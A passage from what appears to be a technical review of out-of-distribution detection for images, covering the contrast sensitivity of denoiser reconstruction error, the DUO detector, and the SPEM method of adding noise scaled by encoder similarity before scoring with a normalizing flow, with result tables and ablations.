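The difference in difficulty can be negative and outweigh the mismatch, which is never negative. Foreign images that are easy enough to denoise therefore have smaller errors than in-distribution images, even with a perfect denoiser. The formula closely resembles the split of the likelihood into entropy and KL divergence, which allows the same kind of reversal.

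A one-pixel example shows how contrast affects reconstruction error. Suppose that familiar values have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the added noise also has variance 1. The best denoiser for familiar values halves each noisy value, so its average squared error on values with mean 0 and standard deviation s is (s² + 1)/4. This error is 0.5 for familiar values. It is only 0.31 for foreign values with s = 0.5, but doubling their contrast raises it to 0.5. Changing the contrast of foreign values can therefore give them the same average reconstruction error as familiar ones, just as it can match their likelihoods.

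The denoiser's derivative here is ½ for every input, so the eigenvalue is the same at any contrast but can't detect any foreign value. Real denoisers respond differently to smooth and detailed regions, so changing the contrast could change their eigenvalues. Shoushtari and colleagues didn't test contrast changes or other corruptions, so the size and direction of any effect are unknown.

DUO combines reconstruction error with the sensitivity of the denoiser's internal features to small changes in the input. It uses rotated and flipped copies of familiar images to choose the internal layer, so it needs no foreign validation images. Javid and colleagues report that DUO's average AUROC is about 6 points above that of the strongest earlier method, and that it runs more than 30 times faster than EigenScore. Those gains come from comparisons between whole datasets, which don't show how the score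 responds to contrast.

### Adding noise according to similarity

The methods so far try to avoid the effect of low-level image statistics. Kim and Yoon use that effect deliberately. In their experiment with noise added only to SVHN, a standard deviation of about 0.01, or 2.6 gray levels, was enough for nearly perfect detection. A real detector doesn't know which images are foreign, so their method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), uses an encoder to guess:

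1. Train a flow on the familiar images.
2. Pass the familiar training images through a ResNet-152 that has already learned from ImageNet, limit unusually large feature values, and store the features in a memory bank.
3. Compute the features of the test image and find its highest cosine similarity, λ, to any entry in the bank.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α to the test image, where α is usually 0.4 and pixel values run from 0 to 1.
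5. Compute the flow's likelihood for the noisy image and flag the image if the likelihood is low.

In an example with invented similarity values, a photograph with a similarity of 0.95 receives noise of about 5 gray levels, and a house number with a similarity of 0.70 receives about 31. No density model can encode the noisy photographs in fewer than about 4.4 bits per dimension on average, or the noisy house numbers in fewer than about 7.0. Before the noise, Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow averaged 3.46 for photographs and 2.39 for house numbers. The noise raises the entropy of the foreign images far more than that of the familiar ones, which removes the advantage that low entropy had given the foreign images.

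Kim and Yoon tested SPEM on ten dataset pairs with a residual flow. The table also includes similarity alone as a detector, and SPEM-noise, a variant that discards the test image after computing λ and gives the flow only Gaussian noise of the chosen strength.

| Familiar and foreign sets | Likelihood alone | SPEM | SPEM-noise | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 2.6% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
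| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 2.8% | 93.6% | 94.6% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 63.5% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| FashionMNIST and MNIST | 88.0% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SPEM greatly improves on the plain likelihood, but similarity alone does at least as well on nine of the ten pairs. SPEM-noise shows why, because its flow never receives the test image and gets information about it only through the strength of the noise, which λ determines. The likelihood falls as the noise grows, so the flow in effect converts the encoder's similarity into another score. Almost all of the gain on these pairs therefore comes from the pretrained encoder. Kim and Yoon don't claim to beat similarity alone. They present the comparison with the plain likelihood as a test of the entropy explanation, and the result is strong for that purpose.

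They also looked for a case where the flow adds something. With SVHN as the familiar set, they replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separated familiar from foreign images only moderately (AUROC of about 76%). SPEM reached 81.6% on CIFAR-10, so the flow did contribute, but the plain likelihood already scores 99.7% on this pair. Adding noise according to a weak similarity signal destroyed much of the flow's information, which is a risk whenever the encoder doesn't suit the images.

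In the ablations, results also depended heavily on the encoder. With Glow as the flow, removing the limit on large feature values lowered the AUROC from 97.7% to 91.2% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and from 86.6% to 75.7% on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. A larger encoder wasn't always better. For FashionMNIST and MNIST with the residual flow, the AUROC was 96.4% with ResNet-50, 86.2% with ResNet-101 and 92.1% with ResNet-152. The noise strength mattered less. Results changed little for α between 0.3 and 0.5, although Kim and Yoon checked this on the same dataset pairs they used for evaluation.

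Kim and Yoon tested SPEM on corrupted images, with MNIST as the in-distribution set and the 15 corruptions of MNIST-C as out-of-distribution. SPEM detected fog, impulse noise and frosted glass almost perfectly, but reached only 61.8% on rotated digits and 70.3% on shifted ones. Similarity alone gave nearly the same results. SPEM beat it by at most 0.9 points, on brightness, and trailed it by at most 2.0 points, on changes of scale.

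MNIST-C has no separate contrast corruption, and Kim and Yoon didn't test sets such as SVHN-C(2.0). If a contrast factor is chosen to match the plain likelihoods, they will probably no longer match after SPEM adds its noise, unless the factor also changes the similarities. Whether it does depends on the encoder, and an attacker could search directly for a factor that raises the similarity.
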